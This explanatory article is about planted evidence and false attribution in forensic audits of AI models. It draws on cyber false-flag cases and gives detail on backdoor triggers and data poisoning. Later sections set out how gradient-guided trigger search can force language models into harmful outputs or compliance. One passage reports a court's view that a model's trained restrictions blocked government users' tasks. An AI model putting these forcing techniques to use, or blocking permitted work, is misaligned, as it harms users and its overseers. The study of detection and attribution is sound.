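# Planted evidence and false attribution in forensic analysis of AI models

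## What a model audit claims and who could fake its evidence

Forensic analysis of an AI model examines the model, its answers and its records to work out what it does, where it came from and who is answerable for it. A developer can lose contracts or end up in court if an analysis finds that its model hides a backdoor or that it copied another company's work. Planted evidence is evidence of wrongdoing that someone made or placed so that an innocent party is blamed. This risk is familiar from criminal law and computer security, and it also applies to AI models because auditors mostly examine text, numbers and log files, which other people can also write.

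A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, is stored as a file of numbers called *weights*. There are often many billions of them, and they determine what the model does with an input. The developer sets the weights by running an algorithm that gradually adjusts them until the model is good at predicting a huge body of text, the *training data*. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller set of examples. Anyone with a copy of the weights can do it, not just the developer. Some developers publish their weights ("open-weight" models), while others keep them on their own servers and sell access to the model's answers.

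A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that someone deliberately put into a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the *trigger*. The trigger may be a fixed string, such as a rare word or a line of dead code, or a concept, such as a topic, a date or an author. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, an article from a security vendor, distinguishes these two kinds of trigger and cites an experiment on code models in which about 20 poisoned samples among 450,000 were enough to plant a working backdoor.

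### What an auditor can inspect

Some auditors can only send prompts and read replies. This lets them demonstrate a behaviour they already suspect, but it is a poor way to discover one, because they have to guess the prompt that triggers it.

An auditor who has the model's weights has more options. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, describes two. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is quick and works best on small models when the auditor has others to compare them with, but it is less effective on large ones. Trigger inversion uses optimisation to search for an input that makes the model produce a given output. It takes far more computing, and it was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's contests.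 According to the report, the traditional methods become infeasible for large language models because there are so many possible inputs and triggers can be so subtle.

Training records, the third thing an auditor might see, show which data went in, when, and who approved it. Outsiders seldom get them. Many organisations take their models from vendors or public repositories and know little about how they were trained, so Reese and colleagues' programme concentrated on finished models.

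In *Towards AI Forensics*, an early attempt to treat this as detective work, Schneider and Breitinger (2020) start from a past incident and ask whether the AI system caused it, and why. In their fictitious case, an attacker alters a delivery drone's image recognition so that it treats the victim as a delivery point and drops an object on them. The attacker then restores the original software to hide the change. Schneider and Breitinger sort the evidence by whether investigators have the training data, the system's past inputs and outputs, and the suspect system itself or only a similar one, and by how much of the system's internals they can inspect. They warn that investigators can rarely rebuild an identical model, because training uses random starting values, random ordering of the data and hardware that does not produce exactly the same results each time.

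They suggest that training data might be sufficient on its own to establish malicious intent, but that holds only if the suspect put the data there. In their drone scenario, the guilty party is hiding evidence. Someone who wants to frame a developer will plant it instead, and a training set with millions of documents from strangers is a convenient place to do so.

### Five claims in one finding

An audit report may conclude that the developer backdoored its model. That conclusion contains five claims, and each needs its own proof.

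1. Identity: the file or service that the auditor tested is the developer's model, and nobody altered it on the way.
2. Behaviour: the model does what the report describes when the trigger is present, and otherwise does not.
3. Insertion: somebody put the behaviour in, and it did not arise by itself.
4. Authorship: the party that the report names is the one who put it in.
5. Intent: that party meant to create a hidden behaviour, and did not, say, leave a test feature in by mistake.

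Backdoor-like behaviour in a model does not prove that someone inserted a backdoor, because ordinary training can produce natural backdoors, weaknesses that work the same way but that nobody planted. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) names both malicious activity and benign failure as possible sources of such behaviour.

An accusation most easily goes wrong when it moves from what a model does to who made it do so. In an invented example, an auditor downloads Heron, a coding model made by a company called Northgate, from a public repository. She asks it for a login page 200 times, and half of the requests include the comment "kestrel build" at the top of the file. The model leaves out a password check in 91 of the 100 programs requested with the comment and in 2 of the 100 requested without it. A colleague then remembers that Kestrel is the internal name of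 a team at Northgate, and the auditor publishes a report titled "Northgate planted a backdoor in Heron".

The 91 and the 2 are strong evidence of the behaviour, and another thousand requests would strengthen it, but this evidence doesn't show who caused the behaviour. The auditor would have got the same numbers if a third party had fine-tuned the copy in the repository, or if a stranger had seeded public code with the phrase before Northgate collected it. The team name doesn't settle the question either, because anyone who knows the name can type it, and a forger who wanted Northgate to take the blame would choose that word.

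Uncertainty also accumulates from one claim to the next. Suppose a reader gives identity a probability of 95 per cent, behaviour 99, insertion 70, authorship 60 and intent 80, each assuming the earlier claims hold. Every step is more likely than not, but the whole accusation has a probability of 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.70 × 0.60 × 0.80, or about 32 per cent.

### Hashes, signatures and commitments

Identity is the easiest of the five to prove if the developer prepared for it. A *hash* is a short code that a program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same code, changing one character gives a completely different code, and nobody can in practice make a second file with the same code. If Northgate had published Heron's hash on release day, the auditor could have computed the hash of her download and known within minutes whether she had the original.

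A *digital signature* ties a file to a secret key. Only someone with the key can produce the signature, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A valid signature on Heron would show that Northgate's key had signed exactly this file, but not that Northgate was honest or that nobody had stolen the key.

A *commitment* fixes a file's content at a date without revealing it. The owner publishes only a hash, usually of the file together with a random number so that outsiders cannot test guesses, and reveals the file if there is a dispute. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, use commitments in disputes over copied models. They distinguish an accuser who makes the claim, a suspect who holds the model in question and a judge who decides. These roles fit any accusation about a model. In their setup, the accuser must commit to its own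 model and test questions, with a timestamp that the judge can verify. The timestamp proves that the material existed by that date, but not that it is genuine, since a dishonest accuser can commit to a forgery.

### Who could forge the evidence

A rival firm might fake evidence to win a competitor's customers. A state might do it to push a foreign supplier out of its market, or to make its own sabotage look like someone else's. Insiders can have a grievance or be in someone's pay, and an outside data supplier that delivered bad material has reason to blame others. A dishonest auditor can make money from alarming findings. A developer whose model failed through carelessness may also prefer to blame a saboteur.

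What each of them needs depends on the kind of evidence. The table's entries are inferences from what that evidence consists of. "Open weights" means the developer has published the model's weights.

| Evidence to forge | Rival firm or state | Outside data supplier | Dishonest auditor | Insider or developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger in a model nobody tampered with | Customer access; open weights make the search easier | Same as a rival | The access that comes with the audit | Weights already at hand |
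| Real backdoor planted through training data | A web page or code repository that the developer collects | Its own deliveries | A public page, like any outsider | The data set itself |
| Backdoor in an altered copy | Open or stolen weights | Open or stolen weights | Weights received for the audit | Weights already at hand |
| False claim of copying | Data similar to the suspect's; no access to its model | Its own stock of data | Similar data, or control of the test | Similar data, when accusing another firm |
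| Fake transcript or watermarked text | Nothing for a transcript; sample answers for a watermark | Same as a rival | Same as a rival | Real logs or the watermark key |
| Misleading reading of a model's interior | Open or stolen weights, and an auditor who accepts the altered file | Same as a rival | Control of the tool and choice of results | Control over which file the auditor gets |
| The model's own "confession" | Customer access and selective quotation | Text that teaches the model the statement | Choice of prompts | Fine-tuning or hidden instructions |
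| False training records | A break-in or a helper inside | Its own delivery records | Altered copies of what it received | Permission to edit the logs |

The row on copying is based on experiments by Liu and colleagues, in which the false accuser knows nothing about the suspect's model, not even its design, and needs only data of the same kind as the suspect trained on. In the other rows, publishing the weights makes the largest difference, because it gives an outside rival the same material to work with as an employee. In the bottom row, training records are the best evidence on authorship, but the party that holds them has the most to lose from them.

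As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public case of someone planting evidence against an AI developer. The closest case is a dispute over an alleged mistake, brought by a company that does not develop AI models. Axios' *Lawsuit accuses AI security company of publishing hallucinated findings* (2026) reports that the video company MeetingTV sued the security firm Koi over a report that tied it to a Chinese hacking operation. Koi later removed one of MeetingTV's domains and wrote that no evidence connected it with the attackers, but other security vendors had labelled the company's domains malicious, so the damage spread without any planted evidence. The lack of known cases is weak reassurance, because successfully planted evidence would appear in the public record as a true finding.

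### The designation of Anthropic

A developer can suffer serious harm before anyone produces evidence of a backdoor. In March 2026 the US Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, designated Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, a supply chain risk, a label that shuts a supplier out of sensitive government systems. The designation arose from a contract dispute. The department wanted to use Claude for every lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Under Secretary Emil Michael warned in a memorandum that the department would be operating a black box under a hostile party's control, which "could contain hidden biases or backdoors".

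The department relied on two statutes, and two courts reached opposite results. One statute concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (27 August 2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that nothing in the government's record described, even at a high level, how a backdoor for such sabotage would work. Anthropic had submitted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once the department has installed it. The department and its cloud providers also test each new version before use. The government then argued instead that a future version might arrive "poisoned", but conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. Its only remaining ground specific to Anthropic was trust. Lin ruled that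 the government had unlawfully retaliated against a critic, though she accepted that the department may choose whichever AI vendor it likes.

The other statute is broader and covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under this statute by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority reasoned that Anthropic admits to training restrictions into Claude, that those restrictions had more than once stopped tasks requested by government users, and that a dispute over a military operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a commentary by CCIA, an industry group that backed Anthropic in the case, highlights the majority's view that the statute concerns what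 Anthropic does and not why. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the law as aimed at subversion "carried out through deceptive means".

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the majority's rule gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The petition was still pending in late November, when Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

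*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) raises a serious objection on the government's side, that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty an army faces when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. A buyer does not need proof of sabotage to stop buying, but an official label of security risk does more than end a purchase. Here the label rested largely on the firm's ability to shape its own model, which every developer has. Nobody had to prove a secret insertion, and the appeals majority did not require bad intent. If that reading survives, a forger would have less to fake, because demonstrating a behaviour that the developer could obviously have put there might be enough to have a company excluded.

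## False flags and planted files in cyber investigations

Investigators of computer intrusions have dealt with planted evidence for years, and in several cases have published how they recognised it. They call an attack made to look like someone else's work a *false flag*. One of the best documented false flags hit the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea.

### The copied header in Olympic Destroyer

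On 9 February 2018, during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, malicious software spread through the networks that served the Games. It deleted files and kept thousands of computers from restarting. Visitors could not print their tickets, and reporters at the ceremony lost Wi-Fi. Researchers later named the software Olympic Destroyer.

The malware's *wiper*, the component that destroys files, worked much like one from the Lazarus group, a hacking team sponsored by North Korea. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, considered this weak evidence of a connection because only the Lazarus version renamed and deleted each file after overwriting it. But the company found a much closer match in a part of the file that few people look at.

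Windows programs built with Microsoft's standard tools contain an undocumented block of data called the *Rich header*. The linker, which joins a program's compiled parts into one file, writes it automatically. The header lists the tools that made the parts, their version numbers and how many parts each tool made. The Olympic wiper's header was identical to the one in a Lazarus sample, and no other file in Kaspersky's database had it, according to SecurityWeek's *Sophisticated False Flags Planted in Olympic Destroyer Malware*.

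Kaspersky then checked the header against the program itself and found that somebody had copied the header from a Lazarus file. The header listed tools from Visual Studio 6, a Microsoft development kit from the 1990s, which fitted the Lazarus sample. But the Olympic wiper refers to a Windows library that did not exist when Visual Studio 6 came out, and it begins with a start-up routine that only Visual Studio 2010 produces. The researchers also examined the header that Visual Studio 2010 writes when it builds almost identical code. That header listed no Visual Studio 6 tools, and it listed 58 parts from the C compiler, compared with 11 in the wiper's header.

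A second copy of the wiper supported this conclusion. Someone in France had uploaded it to a malware-scanning service on the day of the attack, under the name "olymp.exe". Its Rich header looked genuine, and it lacked the first version's one-hour delay before shutdown. Kaspersky inferred that the attackers had compiled it in a hurry and forgotten to swap the header. The compilation time in the file is 10:42, presumably GMT. US prosecutors later put the launch of the wiper at about 7:42 p.m. Korean time, or 10:42 GMT. Attackers can fake a compilation time too, so the header is the better evidence.

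The mismatch proves that somebody forged the header, but not who. Lazarus itself could have planted a clumsy forgery of its own mark to look framed. Kaspersky noticed the match on 13 February but did not link the attack to Lazarus, because the match seemed too good to be true. Vitaly Kamluk, who led Kaspersky's research in the region, told SecurityWeek that the attackers had expected someone to find the header and had relied on the forgery being very hard to prove. Game-theoretic models of blame describe this kind of planning around investigators' reasoning.

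### Conflicting clues

Some security firms had blamed North Korea, while others had blamed China or Russia. Talos, the threat research group at the network company Cisco, examined the clues in the malware and found that most of them were available to anyone. In the table, APT3 and APT10 are hacking groups that analysts link to China, and NotPetya is a destructive program that spread from Ukraine in 2017.

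| Clue in Olympic Destroyer | Pointed to | How someone else could have produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Looks for a file called "evtchk.txt" | Lazarus | A published report on a bank theft listed similar names |
| Overwrites only the first 4,096 bytes of large files | Lazarus | The routine was publicly documented |
| Shares 18.5 per cent of its code with a password stealer | APT3 | Both build on Mimikatz, a free tool |
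| Uses a particular function to generate encryption keys | APT10 | No explanation; one firm had seen it only in APT10's malware |
| Spreads through Windows administration tools and passes on stolen passwords | NotPetya | The tools are legitimate and widely available |
| Contains data structures from a known exploit but never uses them | NotPetya | The exploit code was public, and the leftovers may be a trap |

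Talos concluded that the malware alone was not enough to identify the attacker unambiguously. It added that spy agencies with intercepted messages or informants might know more, but would be the least likely to share it. Recorded Future reached a similar conclusion five days after the attack in *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018). A program can calculate exactly what share of two files' code matches, but an expert still has to judge what the match means. If analysts accept very small overlaps, they can make a coherent case for linking the same file to North Korea, China or Russia. Recorded Future suspected that the scattered overlaps were a sign of a false flag.

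Evidence that anyone could have faked may still be genuine. One of the clues that Talos discounted, a link to NotPetya, pointed to the right people if the later US charges are correct, because two of the officers accused of writing Olympic Destroyer are also accused of writing parts of NotPetya. Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* noted that the attackers used a hosting provider and a privacy service that the company had previously seen the Russian-speaking group Sofacy use. These services pointed to the right country but apparently to the wrong group.

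### What the 2020 charges relied on

In October 2020 a grand jury in Pittsburgh charged six officers of Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2020) describes at length what people did before and after the attack, with little about the form of the malware.

According to the indictment, the officers sent emails from a fake Olympic address to 29 accounts at the organising committee's domain on 28 November 2017. They began preparing the malware attack on 4 December, the day before the International Olympic Committee suspended Russia's team for doping. By 21 December they were inside the network of an IT company that supported the Games, and in late January they copied login details from more than 16,000 of its computers and servers. The indictment names the officer who worked in January on the code that stopped computers from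 restarting. It also links an email campaign to the malware through shared infrastructure. According to it, someone logged in to a server in Moscow 41 minutes after the wiper's launch to look for news about an Olympic timekeeping company.

A forger could fake any one of these traces, but faking all of them would have required staging months of activity on the systems of several companies that had no part in the plot. In *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020), the US Department of Justice thanked Google, Facebook, Twitter and Talos for their help, which suggests that records held by such companies mattered.

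The indictment also states that the conspirators studied Lazarus samples in the months before the attack to imitate them. It does not explain how prosecutors know this, and the charges remain accusations. Britain's cybersecurity agency separately assessed that the same unit was "almost certainly (95%+)" responsible. The UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) adds that the unit tried to pass as both North Korean and Chinese hackers.

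### Stolen tools and disguised text

Kaspersky could expose the Olympic forgery because the attackers had put a foreign header on their own program. An attacker who steals another group's tools avoids that problem. The US National Security Agency and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described such a case in October 2019, in two versions of one advisory (NSA, 2019; NCSC, *Turla group exploits Iranian APT to expand coverage of victims*, 2019). Turla, a group suspected to be based in Russia, had broken into Iranian hackers' systems and taken victim lists, login details, records of the hackers' keystrokes and the code needed to build their tools. It then used two of these tools, Neuron and Nautilus, against its own targets, and delivered further software through the Iranians' control servers.

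The agencies judged that Neuron was "very likely" Iranian, so an analyst who examined only a Neuron file would have found no sign of forgery. The British agency had published two advisories about Turla's use of the tools before it worked out where they came from. The evidence that Turla was using someone else's tools came from its behaviour. On some victims' machines, the tool had been installed from an address linked to Iranian hackers, and a Turla address connected to it later. Turla also scanned more than 3,500 internet addresses in at least 35 countries for Iranian backdoors (hidden entrances to a server), which the Iranian operators would presumably not have needed to do, since they would have known where they had put them.

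The agencies describe this as spying for Turla's own purposes and do not say that Turla wanted Iran to take the blame. Such spying can still mislead investigators much as a deliberate false flag would, because knowing who wrote a tool does not establish who used it. Auditors of an AI model can confuse the two just as easily.

People also dispute the intent behind Marble, a CIA tool for hiding the text inside malicious programs. WikiLeaks' *Vault 7* (2017) release included 676 of Marble's source files. WikiLeaks argued that the tool allowed a "forensic attribution double game", in which the CIA could make a program look as if a Chinese speaker had written it and then add signs of an attempt to hide the Chinese. The tool's documentation, which SecurityWeek quotes, mentions only "flexible and easy-to-use obfuscation".

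Experts interviewed in CyberScoop's *WikiLeaks is probably exaggerating what’s in its latest CIA leak* sided with the modest reading. The foreign-language text in Marble is close to gibberish, which might fool an antivirus program but not a person who reads the language. Jonathan Nichols, a security researcher, said the tool works by a fixed, reversible method, so an analyst with enough samples would recognise the pattern. He thought a government planning a false flag would do better to hire programmers who speak the language. These are good reasons to doubt that the CIA built Marble to frame anyone, though someone could still have used it carelessly for that purpose. Recognising the pattern also requires many samples, so an investigator with a single file could not do it.

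### Files planted on activists' computers

Planted evidence can send people to prison. In 2018 Indian police arrested a group of activists in the Bhima Koregaon case, partly because of documents from their computers. Police had seized the computer of one of the activists, Rona Wilson, on 17 April. His defence hired Arsenal Consulting (2021), a US digital forensics firm, to examine its contents.

Arsenal traced the intrusion to an afternoon in June 2016, when someone using the email account of Varavara Rao, a co-defendant, repeatedly urged Wilson to open a document. Wilson thought he was opening a Dropbox link, but it installed NetWire, a program that lets an attacker control a computer remotely. Arsenal concluded that the attacker's main aims were surveillance and "incriminating document delivery", and that the attacker had used NetWire to put the documents on the machine, as The Quint's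 *Malware Used to Plant Evidence in Bhima Koregaon Accused’s Laptop?* reports. Arsenal's third report reached the same conclusion about the laptop of another defendant, Surendra Gadling, and traced that infection to an email from February 2016, according to The Register (2021).

The text of a planted letter may contain no mistakes, so Arsenal looked at how the files had arrived. The attacker's NetWire malware kept encrypted logs of what it captured, and Arsenal wrote software to find and decrypt them anywhere on the disk that held the forged evidence. According to The Wire, Arsenal recovered logs from 57 days between late 2016 and the day of the seizure. The logs recorded Wilson browsing, typing passwords and editing documents.

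India's National Investigation Agency rejects these findings. NewsClick's *Forensic Report Finds Malware Use to Plant Evidence Against Jailed Activists* quotes an agency official who called Arsenal's report an attempt to tarnish the investigation and said that nothing in the Pune state forensic laboratory's report suggested planted files or a compromised device. That objection matters only if the laboratory searched for malware, because an examiner who only extracts documents will not notice how they got onto the device. The case was still before the courts in August 2026, when a special court refused to cancel the bail of four of the accused, according to Joshi's *Mumbai Court rejects NIA plea to cancel bail of four accused*.

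### Imitating another programmer's style

Investigators also look at how a program is written, since programmers have habits as writers do. In *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning*, Quiring, Maier and Rieck (2019) measured how easily a machine can forge those habits. They collected 1,632 programs by 204 people from a Google programming contest, all solving the same eight tasks. They rebuilt two leading attribution systems, one analysing vocabulary and syntax and the other only vocabulary. On programs for a task they had not been trained on, the first system picked the right author out of 204 in 90 per cent of cases and the second in 88 per cent.

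The attack rewrites a program without changing its results, for example by turning one kind of loop into another, swapping the command that prints output or renaming a variable. A search procedure borrowed from game-playing software tries sequences of these edits, submits each version to the attribution system and builds on the edits that raise the system's score for the programmer being framed. The forger needs to see these scores but doesn't need to know how the system works.

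| Forger's aim and means | Success against vocabulary and syntax | Success against vocabulary only |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the true author | 99.2% | 99.1% |
| Imitate a chosen author, with two samples of that author's code | 77.3% | 81.3% |
| Imitate a chosen author, without samples | 71.2% | 69.1% |
| Imitate a chosen author, with samples but no access to the system | 52% | Not tested |

The imitation figures come from 20 randomly chosen programmers, with each one's code altered to look like the work of each of the others. Most forgeries changed no more than ten lines, in files that averaged 74 lines. Quiring and colleagues also asked 15 people, five of them professionals, to sort six programs into originals and forgeries. They were right 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

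Contest programs are short, and real investigators rarely have a closed list of 204 suspects, so the percentages won't carry over directly to a criminal case. Even so, the last row of the table shows that two tools that measure the same habits are poor checks on each other. In that test, the forger trained a substitute system on separate programs by the same authors and practised on it, and 79 per cent of the forgeries that fooled the substitute also fooled the original. However, the attack stops as soon as the system attributes the program to the desired author, and it doesn't change anything the system doesn't measure, such as the file's save times or the account that uploaded it.

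### Testing a copied feature against the rest

These cases suggest that a feature is weak evidence if it is easy to copy, because a forger is then about as likely to leave it as the real culprit. The file name in Olympic Destroyer was easy to imitate once a report had published similar ones. Forging the Rich header took some knowledge of an undocumented structure, and laying a false trail of logins across several companies would have taken months. Features also become easier to forge over time. Since Kaspersky explained its method, a forger who wants to imitate Lazarus knows to build his program with the same tools.

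Forgeries fail where a copied feature must agree with another that the forger overlooked. An investigator can search for such a conflict deliberately:

1. Note each feature that points to the suspect, and how a stranger could have obtained it.
2. Work out what else would have to be true if the feature were genuine. A Visual Studio 6 header, for example, requires Visual Studio 6 start-up code.
3. Check this in material that the forger could not reach or had no reason to change.

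A mismatch can have an innocent cause, such as a program assembled with unusual tools. Kaspersky addressed this objection by showing that Microsoft's standard linker could not have produced that header for that code. A match is only as reliable as the evidence used for comparison. The tools Turla stole would have looked consistent in every detail on their own, and investigators found the conflict only when they compared the tools with the addresses that controlled them.

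### What carries over to AI models

The rule applies well to any feature of a model that outsiders can see. A trigger phrase, a style of answering or a type of sabotage that someone has already described in public is as easy to copy as the Lazarus wiping routine. In the invented Heron case, the auditor blamed the developer, Northgate, because the trigger phrase contained the name of its Kestrel team. Suppose Northgate finished training Heron in March and named the team in June. The phrase could then hardly have come from the team's name during the original training, and the auditor would have good reason to suspect a later alteration or a coincidence. This mismatch in dates would be the same kind of evidence as the Windows library that was too new for its header.

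As in cyber cases, investigators can also use evidence from outside the model. Uploading an altered copy of Heron requires an account, and fine-tuning it requires computing power, which usually leaves a bill and a login record with another company.

The comparison fails for the contents of the file. Weights have no compiler header. Accompanying files may name the software and settings used, but anyone with a text editor can change those notes without affecting the model. Each training example adjusts many of the same numbers, and the finished weights include no record of which example changed what. Kaspersky could compare a header, a start-up routine and a library reference, but an auditor with only a file of weights has far fewer separate traces to compare.

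Large AI models are also harder to rebuild than ordinary programs. Kaspersky could build nearly the same program with the suspected tools and see which header they produced. Retraining a large model is extremely expensive, and Schneider and Breitinger warned that the result will rarely be identical. An auditor who retrains a model and gets different weights has therefore not shown that the developer's account is false. Unless the developer kept reliable build records, the auditor may have nothing precise to compare the weights with.

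Arsenal could show how the files reached Wilson's computer because the attacker had to break in and left logs behind. Someone can plant training data without breaking in, by putting poisoned text on a public website. The developer's own software collects the page along with millions of others, so an examiner who searches the company's systems for an intruder will not find one.

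## Passing off a natural weakness as a planted backdoor

Someone can also frame a developer without planting anything. Models that nobody tampered with often misbehave on certain inputs, so a forger can search for one of these inputs and present it as a secret trigger. The misbehaviour is real, and only the claim that somebody planted it is false. This is probably the easiest way to fake a backdoor. Because the forger doesn't alter the model, the file's hash matches the developer's release, other people can repeat the demonstration, and investigators have no altered copy or break-in to discover.

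### How a search finds a trigger

Defenders developed trigger inversion to expose backdoors, and a forger can use it unchanged. A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Suppose a forger wants the model to write a particular output y, made up of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, such as a line of code that skips a password check. He looks for the trigger x with the highest value of

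score(x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Each term is the log probability that the model writes the next token of y, given the trigger and the part of y already written. If the trigger has to work in many prompts, the forger sums this score over a sample of prompts.

Nobody can try every string. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁷⁵ possible triggers of 16 tokens. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, compare several shortcuts, of which the most successful was a method called Greedy Coordinate Gradient:

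1. Start with any string of the chosen length.
2. Use the model's weights to estimate how each possible replacement of a single token would change the score.
3. Keep the most promising replacements, run the model on a random selection of them and measure the real scores.
4. Make the best replacement, and repeat until the model writes y.

The forger has a huge number of strings to try and needs only one that works. He can also keep a chosen word in place while the search changes the tokens around it. In the invented Heron case, someone who wanted to blame Northgate's Kestrel team could fix the word "kestrel" and search for the other tokens.

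For a model that classifies images, the trigger is usually a small patch. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, write the altered image as

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ

Here x is the original image, δ is the pattern on the patch, and m is a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel, so the original shows where m is 0 and the pattern replaces it where m is 1. A typical search looks for the m and δ that minimise

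average of L(f(x′), t) + λ × (size of m)

over a set of images. L is large when the model's answer f(x′) differs from the class t that the searcher wants, and λ sets how heavily the search penalises a large patch.

### Triggers in models nobody tampered with

Tao and colleagues used searches of this kind to test whether backdoors exist without an attacker. They downloaded 56 normally trained models and found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. One image classifier assigned 93.82 per cent of the 50,000 validation images in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, to the same wrong class when a patch covered 0.9 per cent of each picture. The deliberately inserted trigger they show for comparison covers 4.6 per cent. In a model that judges whether reviews are favourable, adding the word "tomatoes" flipped the classification of 90 per cent of the test samples.

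Tao and colleagues attribute these weaknesses mainly to the make-up of the training data. For a weakness to count as a natural backdoor, the same alteration must work on most inputs of the targeted kind, and a person must still be able to see what the altered input originally showed. This excludes ordinary adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model once. An auditor demonstrating a backdoor would most likely add the trigger to many different inputs and count how often the model fails, and a natural backdoor would therefore pass this test.

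Existing scanners found at most 65 of the 315 natural backdoors. Tao and colleagues treat this as a shortcoming of the scanners, since an attacker can exploit a natural backdoor as easily as a planted one. But anyone who took one of those 65 as proof that the developer had tampered with the model would have been wrong, and a more thorough search would have given an accuser several times as many to choose from.

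TrojAI, the US intelligence programme on backdoors, later found weaker natural triggers. In its final report, Reese and colleagues describe a test in which researchers optimised patches against clean and poisoned traffic-sign classifiers. On the poisoned models, some patches reproduced the effect of the inserted triggers. The rest worked about equally well on both groups, but small patches on the sign itself, the kind the programme had used as triggers, succeeded less than 80 per cent of the time. The inserted triggers worked almost every time. The classifiers had received some training against such attacks, which may explain why the natural triggers were weaker than in the 2022 results.

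A success rate near 100 per cent is therefore some reason to suspect insertion, but not proof. In one of Tao and colleagues' untouched models, natural triggers caused the model to classify every cat image in the test as a bird.

There is much less evidence on language models. Reese and colleagues found very few studies of natural backdoors in them, and their chapter on the subject mostly examines how poisoned models distribute attention over the words of a prompt.

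### The Trojan Detection Challenge

A 2023 contest tested whether a search can recover triggers that someone has planted. The organisers trained Pythia, a family of open-weight language models, to produce 100 harmful outputs, each in response to any of ten triggers. One trigger was an ordinary sentence about investing in "magic leap", and its output was a Linux system command. The contestants received all 100 outputs and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80.

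The organisers scored the answers on two measures, each from 0 to 1. The first, forcing success, measured how closely the model's output matched the target when the model received the proposed trigger. The second, recall, measured how closely the wording of the proposed triggers matched that of the inserted ones. The results below come from Maloyan and colleagues and are for the smaller of the two models, which has 1.4 billion weights.

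| Method | Forcing success | Recall of the inserted triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy Coordinate Gradient, published version | 0.068 | 0.109 |
| ARCA, a related search method | 0.358 | 0.077 |
| Greedy Coordinate Gradient, winning team's version | 0.987 | 0.167 |
| Random sentences resembling the known triggers | Not reported | 0.14 to 0.17 |

Random sentences score above zero because they share a few words with the real triggers by chance. The winning team could find strings that made the model produce almost any target output, but those strings resembled the inserted triggers no more than guesses would.

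Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024) describe their winning method in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*. They changed the usual score, which weights every output token equally, to concentrate on the least likely token, where the model is most apt to depart from the intended output. With this change and better settings, their search took an average of 17 seconds on one graphics processor to force an output, and it eventually forced all of them. Having the original model's weights, from before the organisers inserted anything, did not help them identify the real triggers. Maloyan and colleagues report that even simple evolutionary searches, which use the model's responses but not its weights, could find strings that forced the outputs.

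A working trigger therefore does not show that anyone planted a backdoor. The contestants found many strings that produced the harmful outputs even though nobody had planted them. An auditor could have reported any of these strings as "the trigger". Its wording would not have been evidence about the person who trained the model, because a search algorithm chose it.

The contest is an imperfect guide to framing, because the models really had learned to produce these outputs. An untouched model might resist more, although the organisers had also trained the contest models to make the search harder. In the other half of the contest, which is a better comparison, teams attacked versions of Llama 2, an open-weight model that Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests. Straznickas and colleagues used the search to make the model begin its answer with a phrase of agreement, but it often went back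 to refusing partway through, in one case adding "Just kidding". A forger will therefore find it easier to fake a short, fixed output, such as one command or one threatening sentence, than sustained sabotage across a long program.

Maloyan's October 2026 thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence Variations*, reanalyses the same contest data, so it adds no independent evidence. He reports forcing success of about 0.99 and recall of about 0.17, compared with 0.14 for random sentences, and concludes that this way of recovering triggers is currently "unsuitable for model auditing". He suspects that the gap between forcing success and recall grows with model size, but has tested only the 1.4-billion-weight version.

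Maloyan's conclusion is right if the audit has to establish which phrase someone inserted, but too broad if it only has to establish whether a model is poisoned. That second task is easier, and trigger inversion did comparatively well on it in TrojAI's contests. A string found by search can also prove that a dangerous behaviour exists and needs fixing, whoever caused it.

### Repeating the search on other models

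An auditor who suspects that a trigger is natural should try it on related models. Suppose Northgate made Heron by fine-tuning a public model. If "kestrel build" also makes the public model leave out the password check, Northgate's fine-tuning did not introduce the behaviour. If only Heron leaves it out, the behaviour probably arose during or after fine-tuning. That doesn't prove that someone planted it, because fine-tuning on clean data can also create weaknesses.

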